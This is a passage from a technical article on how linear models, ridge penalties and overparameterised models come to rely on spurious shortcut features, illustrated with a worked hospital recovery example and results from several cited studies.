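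The researchers argue that the useful input cannot account for a flipped label, so the classifier fits it by putting weight on irrelevant inputs. A larger dataset has more flipped labels and, in this range of sizes, leads to more weight on irrelevant inputs. The researchers then shifted each irrelevant input in the direction that would do the most damage, given the sign of its fitted weight. This case is closer to the 49 random columns than to the note. The irrelevant inputs have no real relation to the label, so their weights should shrink again with enough examples. The study shows that adding data can hurt while the sample is still small relative to the number of inputs, but not that the failure would persist with unlimited data, as the hospital's does.

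### Larger datasets with different contents

In practice, models trained on larger datasets often rely less on shortcuts. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tested many image classifiers on pictures that contained only a misleading feature, without the object. Models first trained on ImageNet-21k, which is larger than the standard ImageNet, tended to be less vulnerable. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the hospital example, because ImageNet-21k also has different contents and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of size.

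*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested possible reasons why CLIP models, which are trained on images with captions, stay unusually accurate on unfamiliar pictures. The study ruled out the size of the training set, the use of captions and the particular loss function as explanations. Changing the source of the training images made a substantial difference.

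*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) varied the mix directly for Tülu 3, an open language model. Tülu 3 tends to add the phrase "i hope it is correct" when it answers two-part mathematics questions, because many of its training examples did so. The researchers trained versions of the model on different numbers of these examples, some with the phrase and some with it removed. The model never used the phrase when no training example contained it. Otherwise, how often it used the phrase depended on the mix of examples with and without it. Another 10,000 hospital records with completed notes would not change the mix, but records with the field blank would.

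## When the shortcut gets weight and when that weight does harm

The note gets a weight of 0.8 no matter how many records the hospital collects. But least squares gives no weight to some other inputs that stop predicting the target after training, and it gives some a weight that does no harm in use. The outcome depends on how the shortcut relates to both the target and the core feature.

### The condition for weight

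Partial regression shows that, with unlimited data and no penalty, least squares gives s weight only if s is still correlated with y after x is accounted for. The covariance that decides this is

Cov(s, y) − Cov(s, x) × Cov(x, y) / Var(x).

The subtracted term is the covariance that s would have with y if x were the only link between them. For the note, the result is 2 − 1 = 1, so the regression gives the note weight.

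Correlation with the target is therefore not enough. Suppose the hospital's table held one of these scores instead of the note:

- **Fitness rating.** A physiotherapist rates each patient's general fitness, u, which affects recovery but is unrelated to the blood measurement. Then y = x + u and s = u + h, where u has variance 1.
- **Triage score.** A nurse works out a score from the blood measurement, with some slips. Then y = x + e as before, and s = x + h.

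The fitness rating and the triage score each have a variance of 1.25 and a covariance of 1 with recovery, so each has a correlation of 0.63 with it. Either would get a weight of 0.8 as the only input. When the model also has the blood measurement x, the fitness rating keeps its weight of 0.8 because it is uncorrelated with x. The triage score's weight drops to 0 because all of its covariance with recovery comes through x. A hospital that screened its columns by their correlation with recovery could not distinguish the two scores.

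A feature can also get weight without being correlated with the target. In an example from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), one input is the target plus noise and the other is the noise alone. The second input, called a suppressor variable, has no association with the target, but weights of 1 and −1 cancel the noise and recover the target exactly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model may need age to correct the reading. Losing a suppressor can also do harm. If the target and the noise both have variance 1 and the noise column becomes all zeros, the model's risk is 1, compared with 0.5 for the best predictor that never used that column.

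The condition applies only to linear prediction. Suppose patients recover worst when their blood measurement x is far from average in either direction, and the laboratory flags such results. The flag contains no information beyond x, but no straight line in x can reproduce it, so least squares gives it weight. By Tanaka and colleagues' definition, the flag would not count as a spurious feature.

### Copies of the core feature

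In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli study a more general version of the triage score setup with many features, d of them core and d spurious. The target is a weighted sum of the core features plus independent noise, and the spurious features may correlate strongly with the core ones.

To measure what a model has learned from the spurious features, the researchers combine the spurious features of one example with the core features of an unrelated one, such as the blue background of a boat with a truck. They then take the covariance between the model's output on this mixture and the target of the example that supplied the spurious features, here the boat. A model that ignores the spurious features scores 0. With one feature of each kind, the measure is the weight on s times the covariance of s with y, which is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for the note and 0 for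 the triage score.

Their Proposition 4.1 covers unpenalized least squares on any training inputs that determine the weights uniquely. The measure is exactly zero when averaged over the noise in the target. For Gaussian inputs, it is also small in almost every individual sample. When the number of examples grows faster than d, its size is at most of order log d / √d.

In the proof, the fitted weights equal the true weights, which are zero on the spurious features, plus an error. The error is a weighted sum of the noise values, with coefficients that depend only on the inputs, so it averages to zero.

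In the hospital example, the estimated weight on the triage score has a standard error of about 2/√n, or 0.2 with 100 records and 0.02 with 10,000. More data removes the weight on this shortcut because the estimate converges to 0 instead of 0.8.

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) describe a common account of why models fail, in which ERM relies indiscriminately on every informative feature, and argue that it leaves a good deal unexplained. Proposition 4.1 is a clear exception to this account, since the spurious features can be highly informative on their own and still get no weight. But the exception holds only when the relation is linear, the core features are measured exactly and there is no penalty. Even a small ridge penalty puts some weight back on the copies.

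### Noise in the core feature

Exact measurement is probably the hardest of these requirements to meet. Suppose recovery depends entirely on a patient's true blood level, which has variance 1, but the laboratory's reading x includes an error of variance 1. The shortcut is again the doctor's note, s = y + h. The note would be useless if the model had the true level, but the model has only the reading.

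Inverse-variance weighting combines the population average of 0, the reading and the note in the ratio 1:1:4, so the reading gets weight a = 1/6 and the note gets b = 2/3. Without the note, the best weight on the reading is 1/2. If the blood test were more accurate and the note's accuracy stayed the same, b would fall to 0.27 at a test error variance of 0.1 and to 0.04 at 0.01.

For least squares, this is the running example on a different scale. The part of recovery that x/2 misses is uncorrelated with x and has variance 0.5, so it takes the place of e, and the note's weight is again 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. Nobody could tell from the three columns whether x is an imprecise measurement of the only cause of recovery or an exact measurement of one cause among several. This matters to the hospital because a more precise test would reduce the note's weight only if x is imprecise.

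Nagarajan and colleagues give a version for a yes-or-no label coded as 1 or −1. The core feature and the shortcut are each the label plus independent Gaussian noise. The best classifier divides each input by its noise variance, adds the results and takes the sign, so it has to use the shortcut. The paper's formula mistakenly divides by the standard deviations. As the noise in the core feature goes to zero, so does the shortcut's share of the total weight.

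The extra input can also be something that people would rather a model ignored. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, give a linear model noisy readings of the features that determine the target, along with a label for which of two groups each person belongs to. The group label adds nothing once the true features are known, but with noisy readings it gets weight even with infinite data. For a single feature, that weight is the product of:

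- the feature's true weight
- the share of the reading's variance within groups that is noise
- the difference between the groups' average feature values

If the true weight is 1 and half of the variance within groups is noise, the model moves the two groups' predictions apart by half the difference in their averages. This reduces the training error, because predictions from the noisy reading alone are too high for one group and too low for the other. But two people in different groups with the same true value then get different predictions.

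Khani and Liang also added noise to real data on school grades, law students' grades and crime rates in US communities. The weight on the group label rose with the noise wherever the groups had different averages. They also analysed what happens if the groups' averages later become equal. A model without the group label immediately has the same average error for both groups, while a model with the label has a gap that shrinks only as new data dilute the old, roughly in proportion to 1/K after K new batches.

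When the real feature is measured with noise, even a shortcut that only copies it can get weight. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use the textbook example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days with two measures of the heat: the recorded temperature and people's ratings of how hot it felt. Temperature accounted for only 40% of the variance in the ratings.

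The correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. It fell to 0.33 after accounting for the ratings, and to −0.02 after accounting for the recorded temperature. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, the link between sales and deaths was statistically significant after accounting for the ratings. Such false findings become more common as the sample grows, because the weight on sales converges to a nonzero value. So even if s is only a copy of the core feature, it can still get weight, unless it copies the recorded values, errors included.

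### From weight to harm

The table below compares the four situations under the three test conditions. In the "reversed" column, the part of s that depends on recovery or fitness changes sign.

| Shortcut | Weight on x | Weight on s | Training risk | Zero | Random | Reversed | Core-only predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's note | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.64 | 3.08 | 5.96 | 1 |
| Fitness rating | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1 |
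| Doctor's note, with a noisy blood test | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 2.39 | 0.5 |
| Triage score | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The note and the fitness rating have the same weight and the same training risk, but a blank note adds 0.64 to the test risk while a blank fitness rating adds nothing. The difference comes from the weight on x. In training, predictions must rise with x at the same average rate as recovery does. If s rises by k for each unit of x, a + bk must equal the core-only weight, so the weight on x is bk lower than it would be without s. When s is blank, the excess test risk is (bk)² × Var(x).

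The note rises by 1 for each unit of x, so the weight on x falls by 0.8. With the noisy blood test, the note rises by only 0.5 per unit of x, so the weight falls by 1/3. Var(x) is 2 here, so the excess is 2/9, or about 0.22. The fitness rating doesn't rise with x at all, so x keeps its full weight. When the rating disappears, the model reduces to the core-only predictor, but only if a blank stands for an average rating.

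Random shortcut values add further error. Tanaka and colleagues prove that if, in use, the shortcut carries no information about the target beyond what the core feature carries, the error is the sum of two parts. The first is the error of the same predictor with its output averaged over the shortcut's values. The second is the variation that the shortcut adds to the output. For notes attached to the wrong patients, these parts are 1.64 and 1.44, for a total of 3.08. For shuffled fitness ratings, they are 1 and 0.8.

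Removing a predictor's reliance on the shortcut therefore improves its performance in these conditions. But averaging out the note still leaves a weight of 0.2 on the blood measurement, so it recovers only part of the loss. The split also doesn't apply to reversed notes, which remain informative.

Ignoring a shortcut can also reduce accuracy. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a model in which the label causes several shortcuts. When the core feature is sometimes wrong, the shortcuts carry extra information, so a robust predictor is less accurate on data like the training data. In the table, this loss of accuracy is the core-only predictor's risk minus the training risk. It is 0.8 for the note or the fitness rating, 0.33 with the noisy blood test and 0 for the triage score. With unlimited data and no penalty, it is zero only when the weight on s is zero.

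Whether the fitted model still beats the core-only predictor depends on how far the shortcut's relation to the target changes. If doctors at another hospital give less extreme scores, so that s = cy + h with c below 1, the fitted model's risk is 1.8 − 2.88c + 1.28c². This stays below the core-only predictor's risk of 1 as long as c is above about 0.32, so the note's slope could fall by about two thirds before the core-only predictor became the better choice.

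### Attraction, switching and failure

A model can give a shortcut some weight without following it, and can follow it without failing. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) gives exact conditions for all three outcomes in a small classification problem. The label, the core feature and the shortcut are each 1 or −1, and both labels are equally common. A feature's agreement with the label is the average of their product: 1 if they always match, 0 if they match half the time and −1 if they never match. The core feature has agreement γ everywhere. The shortcut has an average agreement of ρ across the training environments and ρ′ in use.

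The classifier is logistic regression with a ridge penalty, and its answer is the sign of the weighted total.

Theorem 1 covers a perfect core feature, with γ = 1. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the shortcut gets a positive weight that is smaller than the core feature's. When the two features disagree, the prediction matches the one with the larger weight, so the classifier makes no errors in any environment, even one where the shortcut is always wrong.

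The shortcut gets weight because logistic loss keeps falling as a correct total moves further from zero. With weights w_x and w_s, the total has size w_x + w_s when the inputs agree and w_x − w_s when they disagree. The loss and the penalty both split into one part for each size, so training can set the two sizes separately. Training makes w_x + w_s larger than w_x − w_s because the inputs agree more often than they disagree, and this requires a positive w_s.

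For example, with ρ = 0.8 and a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squared weights, the classifier gives the core feature a weight of about 1.36 and the shortcut about 0.69, even though it doesn't need the shortcut. The total is then 2.05 when the inputs agree and 0.67 when they disagree, so the answer is right either way, but by a smaller margin when they disagree. Least squares without a penalty would give the shortcut no weight here, because a perfect core feature leaves no error for the shortcut to reduce.

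Theorem 2 covers an imperfect core feature whose errors are independent of the shortcut's. If ρ is greater than γ, the shortcut gets the larger weight and the classifier's prediction matches the shortcut on every input. The larger weight switches from the core feature to the shortcut exactly at ρ = γ, whatever the size of the penalty.

Part of the reason is symmetry. Swapping the core feature's weight w_x with the shortcut's weight w_s lowers the average loss by (ρ − γ)/2 × (w_x − w_s) and leaves the penalty unchanged. So when ρ exceeds γ, any classifier with more weight on the core feature does worse in training than the same classifier with its weights swapped.

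Whether relying on the shortcut does harm depends on the conditions where the model is used. A classifier that follows the shortcut has an error rate of (1 − ρ′)/2, compared with (1 − γ)/2 for one that follows the core feature.

| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
| The shortcut gets positive weight | ρ > 0 |
| The answers follow the shortcut | ρ > γ |
| The classifier does worse than the core feature alone | ρ > γ and ρ′ < γ |
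| The classifier does worse than guessing | ρ > γ and ρ′ < 0 |

Li illustrates this with γ = 0.55 and ρ = 0.80. In training, the core feature is wrong 22.5% of the time and the shortcut 10%, so the classifier follows the shortcut. Its error rate is 65% where the shortcut's agreement is −0.30 and 15% where the agreement is 0.70, which is still better than the core feature's 22.5%. The trained classifier is the same in both cases, so inspecting its weights would not show which error rate to expect.

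A finite-sample bound covers a simpler learner that only chooses between copying the core feature and copying the shortcut. With n training examples, it chooses the shortcut with probability at least

1 − exp(−n(ρ − γ)² / 8).

In the illustration, the bound guarantees a probability of at least 54% with 100 examples and 99% with 600. The bound does not cover logistic regression, so Li simulated it 1,400 times at each of 15 sample sizes, from 20 to 600 examples.

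Least squares has the same threshold on these data, giving the shortcut the larger weight whenever ρ exceeds γ. The weights are γ(1 − ρ²)/(1 − γ²ρ²) on the core feature and ρ(1 − γ²)/(1 − γ²ρ²) on the shortcut, or about 0.25 and 0.69 in the illustration. The sudden switch comes from using only the sign of the weighted sum, because the feature with the larger weight then determines the prediction whenever the two features disagree. The hospital uses the predicted number itself, so even a small weight on the note changes the predictions.

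## Ridge penalties and models with more weights than examples

Practitioners often add a penalty on large weights to the training loss, which might be expected to limit a model's reliance on a shortcut. The **ridge penalty** is a constant, L, times the sum of the squared weights. With unlimited records, the hospital's model then minimises

E[(y − ax − bs)²] + L(a² + b²).

At L = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and as L grows, both weights shrink towards 0. The penalty applies equally to both weights, regardless of which input is the core feature. It reduces the weight on the doctor's note without increasing the weight on the blood measurement much, and it can put weight on a shortcut that would have a weight of 0 under least squares.

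### The doctor's note under a ridge penalty

The penalty adds La and Lb to the normal equations:

- 1 = (1 + L)a + b
- 2 = a + (2.25 + L)b

The solution is a = (0.25 + L)/D and b = (1 + 2L)/D, where D = 1.25 + 3.25L + L².

| L | Weight on x | Weight on s | Training risk | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.64 | 3.08 | 5.96 |
| 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 1.58 | 2.53 | 4.82 |
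| 1 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 1.60 | 2.27 | 4.20 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.30 | 1.85 | 1.91 | 2.51 |

As the note's weight b shrinks, more of the recovery is left for the blood measurement x to explain. But the upper equation gives a = (1 − b)/(1 + L), so the penalty also directly shrinks a, the weight on x. This weight peaks at about 0.24, when L is about 0.46, and then declines.

With a blank note, the risk therefore never falls below about 1.58, compared with 1 for the core-only predictor. With random notes, the lowest risk is about 1.9, reached when the penalty is so strong that the model predicts close to the average for everybody. With reversed notes, every value of L gives a risk above 2, the risk of always predicting 0.

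The ratio of the two weights, b/a, is 2 + 0.5/(0.25 + L). As L increases from 0, the ratio falls from 4 towards 2 but never reaches 2, so the note always has more than twice the weight of the blood measurement. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) points out that a very strong ridge penalty makes the weights proportional to the inputs' covariances with the target. This does not help here, because the note's covariance with recovery is twice that of the blood measurement.

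### Why a penalty splits weight between correlated inputs

The nurse's triage score, s = x + h, is a noisy copy of the core feature, and least squares gives it no weight. Under a ridge penalty, the normal equations are 1 = (1 + L)a + b and 1 = a + (1.25 + L)b, so

- a = (0.25 + L) / (0.25 + 2.25L + L²)
- b = L / (0.25 + 2.25L + L²)

| L | Weight on x | Weight on s | Training risk | Zero | Random | Reversed |
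|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 1.08 | 1.29 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.70 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 2.00 |

A ridge penalty of 0.1 moves a fifth of the weight onto a score that adds no new information. This happens because the penalty squares each weight, so splitting one large weight into two small ones reduces it. A weight of 1 on x adds L to the loss, while weights of 0.5 on each input add only L/2 and give almost the same predictions.

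Suppose we move an amount t of weight from x to s. The penalty falls by L(2t − 2t²), and the nurse's slips add 0.25t² to the squared error. When t is small enough, the decrease is larger than the increase, because the decrease is roughly proportional to t and the increase is proportional to t². Any penalty above zero therefore puts some weight on the triage score.

A formula in Emneby and colleagues' paper also shows this effect. Along each of a set of uncorrelated directions in the inputs, the ridge weight is the covariance with the target divided by the variance plus L. The penalty thus multiplies the least-squares weight by variance/(variance + L), which is close to 1 where the inputs vary a lot and close to 0 where they vary little. The blood measurement and the triage score mostly rise and fall together, and the variance in that direction is 2.13. In the perpendicular direction, where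 one rises as the other falls, it is only 0.12. Putting all the weight on x requires weight in both directions. With L = 0.1, the penalty keeps 96% of the weight in the first direction but only 54% in the second, so the model puts some weight on the other input too.

Some of the excess risk in the table comes from ordinary shrinkage, which would happen without any shortcut. A model that uses only the blood measurement, with L = 0.1, has a weight of 0.91 and an excess risk of 0.008. Adding the triage score as an input raises the excess risk to 0.078 when the score later goes blank.

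### How much of the shortcut a larger model learns

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* extends this to many core features and many spurious ones. With one feature of each kind, the paper's measure of shortcut use is b times the covariance of s with y. For the triage score, the measure equals b, and it rises from 0 to 0.31 as L goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. The note is outside the paper's setting because it has information of its own. Its measure only falls, from 1.6 at L = 0 to 1.09 at L = 1.

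Theorem 1 in the paper predicts the measure for a model fitted to a finite sample. With many examples and features, the result is almost the same in every sample, and one can calculate it from the covariance of the inputs, the true weights and the penalty. The calculation is the one for unlimited data, except that a larger effective penalty M replaces L. The two satisfy

L = M(1 − k/n),

where n is the number of examples and k is the sum of variance/(variance + M) over the uncorrelated directions. The quantity k is a count of the weights that the penalty leaves more or less free. With two inputs and 100 examples, k/n is at most 0.02, so M and L are nearly equal. With hundreds of inputs the difference can be large.

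Bombari and Mondelli then distinguish two properties of the shortcut that determine how much of it a model learns. One is its spectrum, or how its variance is distributed over directions, which they use to describe how simple the feature is.

The ridge penalty is smaller when a shortcut is spread over many features, as with a coloured background. Suppose 100 pixels all have the same value, s = x + h. Spreading a total weight of B equally over them gives a sum of squares of B²/100, so the penalty on using the background is a hundredth of what it would be for a single pixel. All the variance of those pixels lies in one direction and adds up to 125. With L = 0.1, the measure of shortcut use is 0.27, compared with 0.21 for the single triage score. If the score's standard deviation were a tenth as large, with the same information in it, the measure would be 0.009, because a faint shortcut needs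 a large weight to have any effect and the penalty discourages large weights.

Ridge results depend on the units of the features. Recording the triage score in different units changes how much the ridge model uses it, whereas least squares would rescale the weight and make the same predictions.

The other property is the shortcut's dependence on the core features. The paper measures it with the Schur complement of the covariance matrix, which describes the variation in one set of features that the other set doesn't explain. For the triage score, this is Var(h), the variance of the nurse's slips. With L = 0.1, the score's weight is 0.48 when there are no slips (the same as the weight of x), 0.21 when the variance is 0.25, and 0.08 when it is 1. The model would therefore rely more on the score if the nurse were more careful, even though the score would still add nothing to the blood measurement.

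### Choosing the penalty by test loss

Analysts usually choose L by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves, under assumptions about the data, that the value with the lowest loss on data like the training data lies in a range where shortcut use rises with L. A slightly weaker penalty would reduce shortcut use but increase the loss.

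With no penalty, the triage score's weight averages zero over samples, but sampling error adds about 2/n to the risk. A small penalty removes some of that error but also shrinks the weights. The best L balances these two effects and is roughly 2/n, far below the value of 0.5 at which the score's weight peaks. With 100 records, the best L is about 0.018. It reduces the average excess risk on familiar patients from about 0.020 to 0.019 and raises the average weight on the triage score from 0 to 0.06.

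Neither change would matter much to the hospital. The conflict is more serious when a model has many inputs relative to the number of examples, because there is more sampling error to remove and the best penalty is larger. The conflict also means that an analyst who tunes L in the ordinary way, without considering the shortcut, will get a model that relies on the shortcut more than unpenalized least squares would.

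Bombari and Mondelli supported the theory with experiments on simulated Gaussian data and two image datasets. Color-MNIST contains handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the digit. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs, from which they took boats and trucks. The images are a useful check because they aren't Gaussian and their class labels aren't weighted sums of pixels plus noise.

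Evidence from neural networks partly points the other way. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tested methods that penalize a network for responding to parts of the input that people have marked as irrelevant. Most practitioners also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training much as a ridge penalty does. The study varied the strength of the decay and the share of training examples that were marked. For several of the methods, how well the network avoided relying on the spurious features depended heavily on the decay and hardly at all on the share of marked examples. The study suggests that weight decay may account for much of the robustness that earlier papers credited to the marks.

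This is compatible with the linear results. A penalty lowers the weight of a shortcut like the note and raises the weight of one like the triage score, at least at first, so whether it lowers or raises a shortcut's weight depends on the data. Unlike the hospital's model, the networks in the study also had a second penalty aimed specifically at the spurious features.

### More weights than examples

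A model with more weights than training examples can usually fit all of them exactly in infinitely many ways. The **minimum-norm solution** is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Ridge regression approaches this solution as L goes to 0. For linear regression, gradient descent that starts with every weight at zero also converges to it.

Suppose the hospital had a single record, with a blood measurement, triage score and recovery all equal to 1. Any weights a on the blood measurement and b on the triage score fit it if a + b = 1, and the pair with the smallest sum of squared weights is a = b = 0.5. The triage score therefore gets half the weight even without a ridge penalty, though it would get none with unlimited data. The result that least squares ignores copies like the triage score on average holds only when there are enough examples to determine the weights uniquely.

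The equation for the effective penalty covers this case too. If L is 0, then either M is 0 or k equals n. With more inputs than examples, k equals n and M is positive. For example, with 200 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and 100 examples, k = 200/(1 + M), which equals 100 when M = 1. Minimum-norm weights are then on average half their true values, as they would be with unlimited data and a ridge penalty of 1.

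Surplus inputs can have this effect even if they are pure noise. Take 100 hospital records with the blood measurement and the triage score, add a very large number q of columns of random numbers, each with variance 10/q, and find the minimum-norm solution. Four steps show what happens:

1. For each patient, ax + bs misses the recovery by some amount r. The random columns have to supply r, because the fit is exact.
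2. The squares of one patient's random numbers add up to about 10, and different patients' numbers are nearly uncorrelated. Supplying r for one patient therefore adds about r²/10 to the sum of squared weights and barely affects the other patients.
3. The total to minimise is a² + b² plus a tenth of the sum of all the r².
4. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 100 turns this into the average squared error plus 0.1(a² + b²).

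That is ridge regression with L = 0.1, so the weights are about 0.72 and 0.21. A new patient's random numbers have almost no effect on the prediction when q is large. The model fits its training data perfectly and has no explicit penalty, yet it uses the triage score as much as the penalized model does. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) has a theorem on this equivalence between low-variance noise features and a ridge penalty, and quotes a description of the method as "arguably bizarre but viable".

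Theorem 2 in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* gives a similar result for the random features model, a neural network with one hidden layer. The first layer's weights stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the output weights. Each hidden unit applies a curved function to a random mixture of the inputs. Part of its output is roughly linear in the inputs, and the rest acts much like the random columns above, as a separate signature for each example. When the network has far more hidden units than examples, it learns as much of the spurious correlation as a linear model with a larger ridge penalty than the one the analyst set. The extra penalty remains even if the analyst sets the penalty to zero, and it is larger for more strongly curved functions.

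The hidden penalty can be too strong for the data. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) reviews findings that, in models with more parameters than examples, the best explicit penalty can be zero or even negative. A negative penalty favors larger weights, which cancels part of the hidden penalty's shrinkage. According to *Getting Better from Worse*, the best penalty may be zero or negative when most of the signal comes from a few high-variance features, while many low-variance noise features already act as a penalty.

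### When deleting the shortcut raises error

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that deleting a redundant shortcut can make predictions worse, even when surplus weights lead the model to use it. In the paper's setting, the core features determine the target without noise, and they also determine the shortcut. Unlike the doctor's note, the shortcut therefore contains no information that the core features lack.

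The smallest case has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and one training example. The target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the shortcut is s = z₁ + αz₂ for a fixed number α. The training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

Without the shortcut, the weight on z₁ must be 2. The weight on z₂ does not affect the fit, so the minimum-norm solution sets it to 0, and the model predicts 2z₁.

With the shortcut, the weights on z₁ and s must add up to 2. The sum of their squares is smallest when both weights are 1, which gives 2, compared with 4 when all the weight is on z₁. The model then predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂ because s = z₁ + αz₂.

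Both models give z₁ the correct weight. The true weight of z₂ is 2, but the model without the shortcut gives it a weight of 0, and the model with the shortcut gives it an implicit weight of α. Deleting the shortcut raises the error if α is between 0 and 4, because α is then closer to the true weight than 0 is. At α = 2 the shortcut makes every prediction exact, and at α = −1 it increases the error on z₂ by 50%.

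In a version with three core features, each with a true weight of 2, the shortcut is z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃ and the training example varies only z₁. The model with the shortcut then has implicit weights of 2 on z₂, which is exactly right, and −2 on z₃, which is worse than 0. Deletion hurts people who differ mainly in z₂ and helps those who differ mainly in z₃. (The paper's text swaps the two groups, but its smaller example has them the right way round.)

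The general formula for the shortcut's weight follows from the same trade. Let θ be the list of true weights for the target and β the list for the shortcut. Let Πθ and Πβ be the parts of those lists that lie in directions covered by the training examples. If the shortcut has weight w, the cheapest weights on the core features that complete the fit are Πθ − wΠβ. The total cost is |Πθ − wΠβ|² + w², where the bars denote the length of a list, and it is lowest at

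w = (Πθ · Πβ) / (1 + |Πβ|²).

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. In the two-feature example, Πθ is (2, 0) and Πβ is (1, 0), so w = 2/(1 + 1) = 1. The shortcut gets weight whenever its pattern overlaps with the target's in the directions the training data cover.

Proposition 1 in the paper states exactly when this weight, w, is useful. Let u be the part of a test example's target that the model without the shortcut misses, and let r be the part of the example's shortcut value that comes from directions absent in training. The model with the shortcut adds wr to the prediction. If c is the best weight for predicting u from r, adding wr reduces the error when w lies between 0 and 2c. Beyond 2c, it overshoots by more than it corrects, and if w and c have opposite signs, it moves predictions the wrong way. In the example, u = 2z₂ and r = αz₂, so c = 2/α, and the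 condition again gives α between 0 and 4.

The training data fix w but contain no information about c. Unless the lists θ and β are proportional, one can choose the core features so that the same two true patterns produce either outcome. This holds even if the target and the shortcut depend on completely different core features.

A model can still use the shortcut when the data are balanced so that the shortcut is uncorrelated with the target. In one of Khani and Liang's examples, the shortcut equals 1 in both training examples, while the target is 1 in one and 0 in the other. The model still gives the shortcut a weight of 1/3, partly because it has no constant term. On two test examples with the same shortcut and target values as the training examples, this model has an average squared error of 0.94, compared with 0.5 for the model that does not use the shortcut.

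All these comparisons assume that s keeps its relation to the core features after training. If s becomes zero in the two-feature example, the model that relied on it predicts z₁ instead of 2z₁, and is wrong even on its training example. Khani and Liang prove that when the shortcut can take any value within its possible range, the worst-case error is always higher for the model that uses it. Deleting s protects against changes in the shortcut, but may reduce accuracy while the relation still holds.

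### Lipstick, earrings and toxic comments

Khani and Liang looked for the same effects in trained classifiers. They trained a small neural network to detect lipstick, using 1,000 labelled celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. The shortcut was an extra input indicating whether the person wore earrings. According to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, people with earrings were almost five times as likely to wear lipstick as not. Khani and Liang averaged the results over 50 runs.

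| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Deleting the earrings input lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point, but accuracy rose 26 points in the smallest group and fell 11 points among people who wore both. For a classifier that has to work for everyone, the model without the input is arguably better despite its lower average. It is also safer, because the accuracy of the model with the input fell to 66.7% when the researchers set that input to the most harmful value for each photograph.

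Deleting one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. In the minimum-norm solution, two overlapping shortcuts share the weight, so removing one increases the weight on the other. The researchers compared a network that had both hair colour and earrings as extra inputs with one that had only earrings. For people with only the earrings feature, accuracy was 37.0% in the first network and 33.3% in the second.

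The toxic-comment classifier was a logistic regression on word frequencies, trained on 500 labelled Wikipedia comments. The shortcuts were 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese". Replacing them all with a neutral marker lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0% but made accuracy much more similar across the terms. The largest difference in accuracy between any two terms fell from 20.5 points to 1.8 among non-toxic comments, and from 70.1 to 28.4 among toxic ones. Accuracy changed most for comments containing "gay", rising by 19 points on the non-toxic ones and falling by 40 on the toxic ones.

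Part of that loss is unrelated to surplus weights. Some comments are toxic about one group and harmless about another, so the term does help predict toxicity. The researchers also found biased labels, such as a toxic rating for a comment that only described a user as gay. A model that reproduces such labels scores higher on a test set with the same bias, so the drop in measured accuracy is hard to interpret.

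When the loss comes from directions the training data never covered, more data should reduce it. The researchers tested this with pairs of handwritten digits, in which the left digit was the target and the right digit matched it 90% of the time. The gap between the models with and without the shortcut shrank as the number of training examples grew, unlike the loss from following the doctor's note.

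Unlabelled examples can cover the missing directions as well. Khani and Liang used the model with the shortcut to label a large unlabelled set, then trained a model without the shortcut on those labels and the original ones. In the linear setting, with more unlabelled examples than core features, the new model makes the same predictions as the first without using s. On CelebA its accuracy was 83.2%, which recovered most of the point lost by removing the shortcut, and accuracy for people wearing only earrings stayed at 58.7%. On the toxic-comment data its accuracy was 89.6%, which recovered about half of the loss. The method copies the first model's predictions in unseen directions, whether they are good or bad, so it is useful only if the shortcut was helping.

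## Gradient descent when the core feature is sufficient

The regression gives the doctor's note weight because the note contains information that the blood measurement lacks. Many shortcuts do not fit this explanation. For example, the shape of a cow in a photograph determines the label, so a classifier that used only the shape would make no errors, but trained classifiers still use the background.

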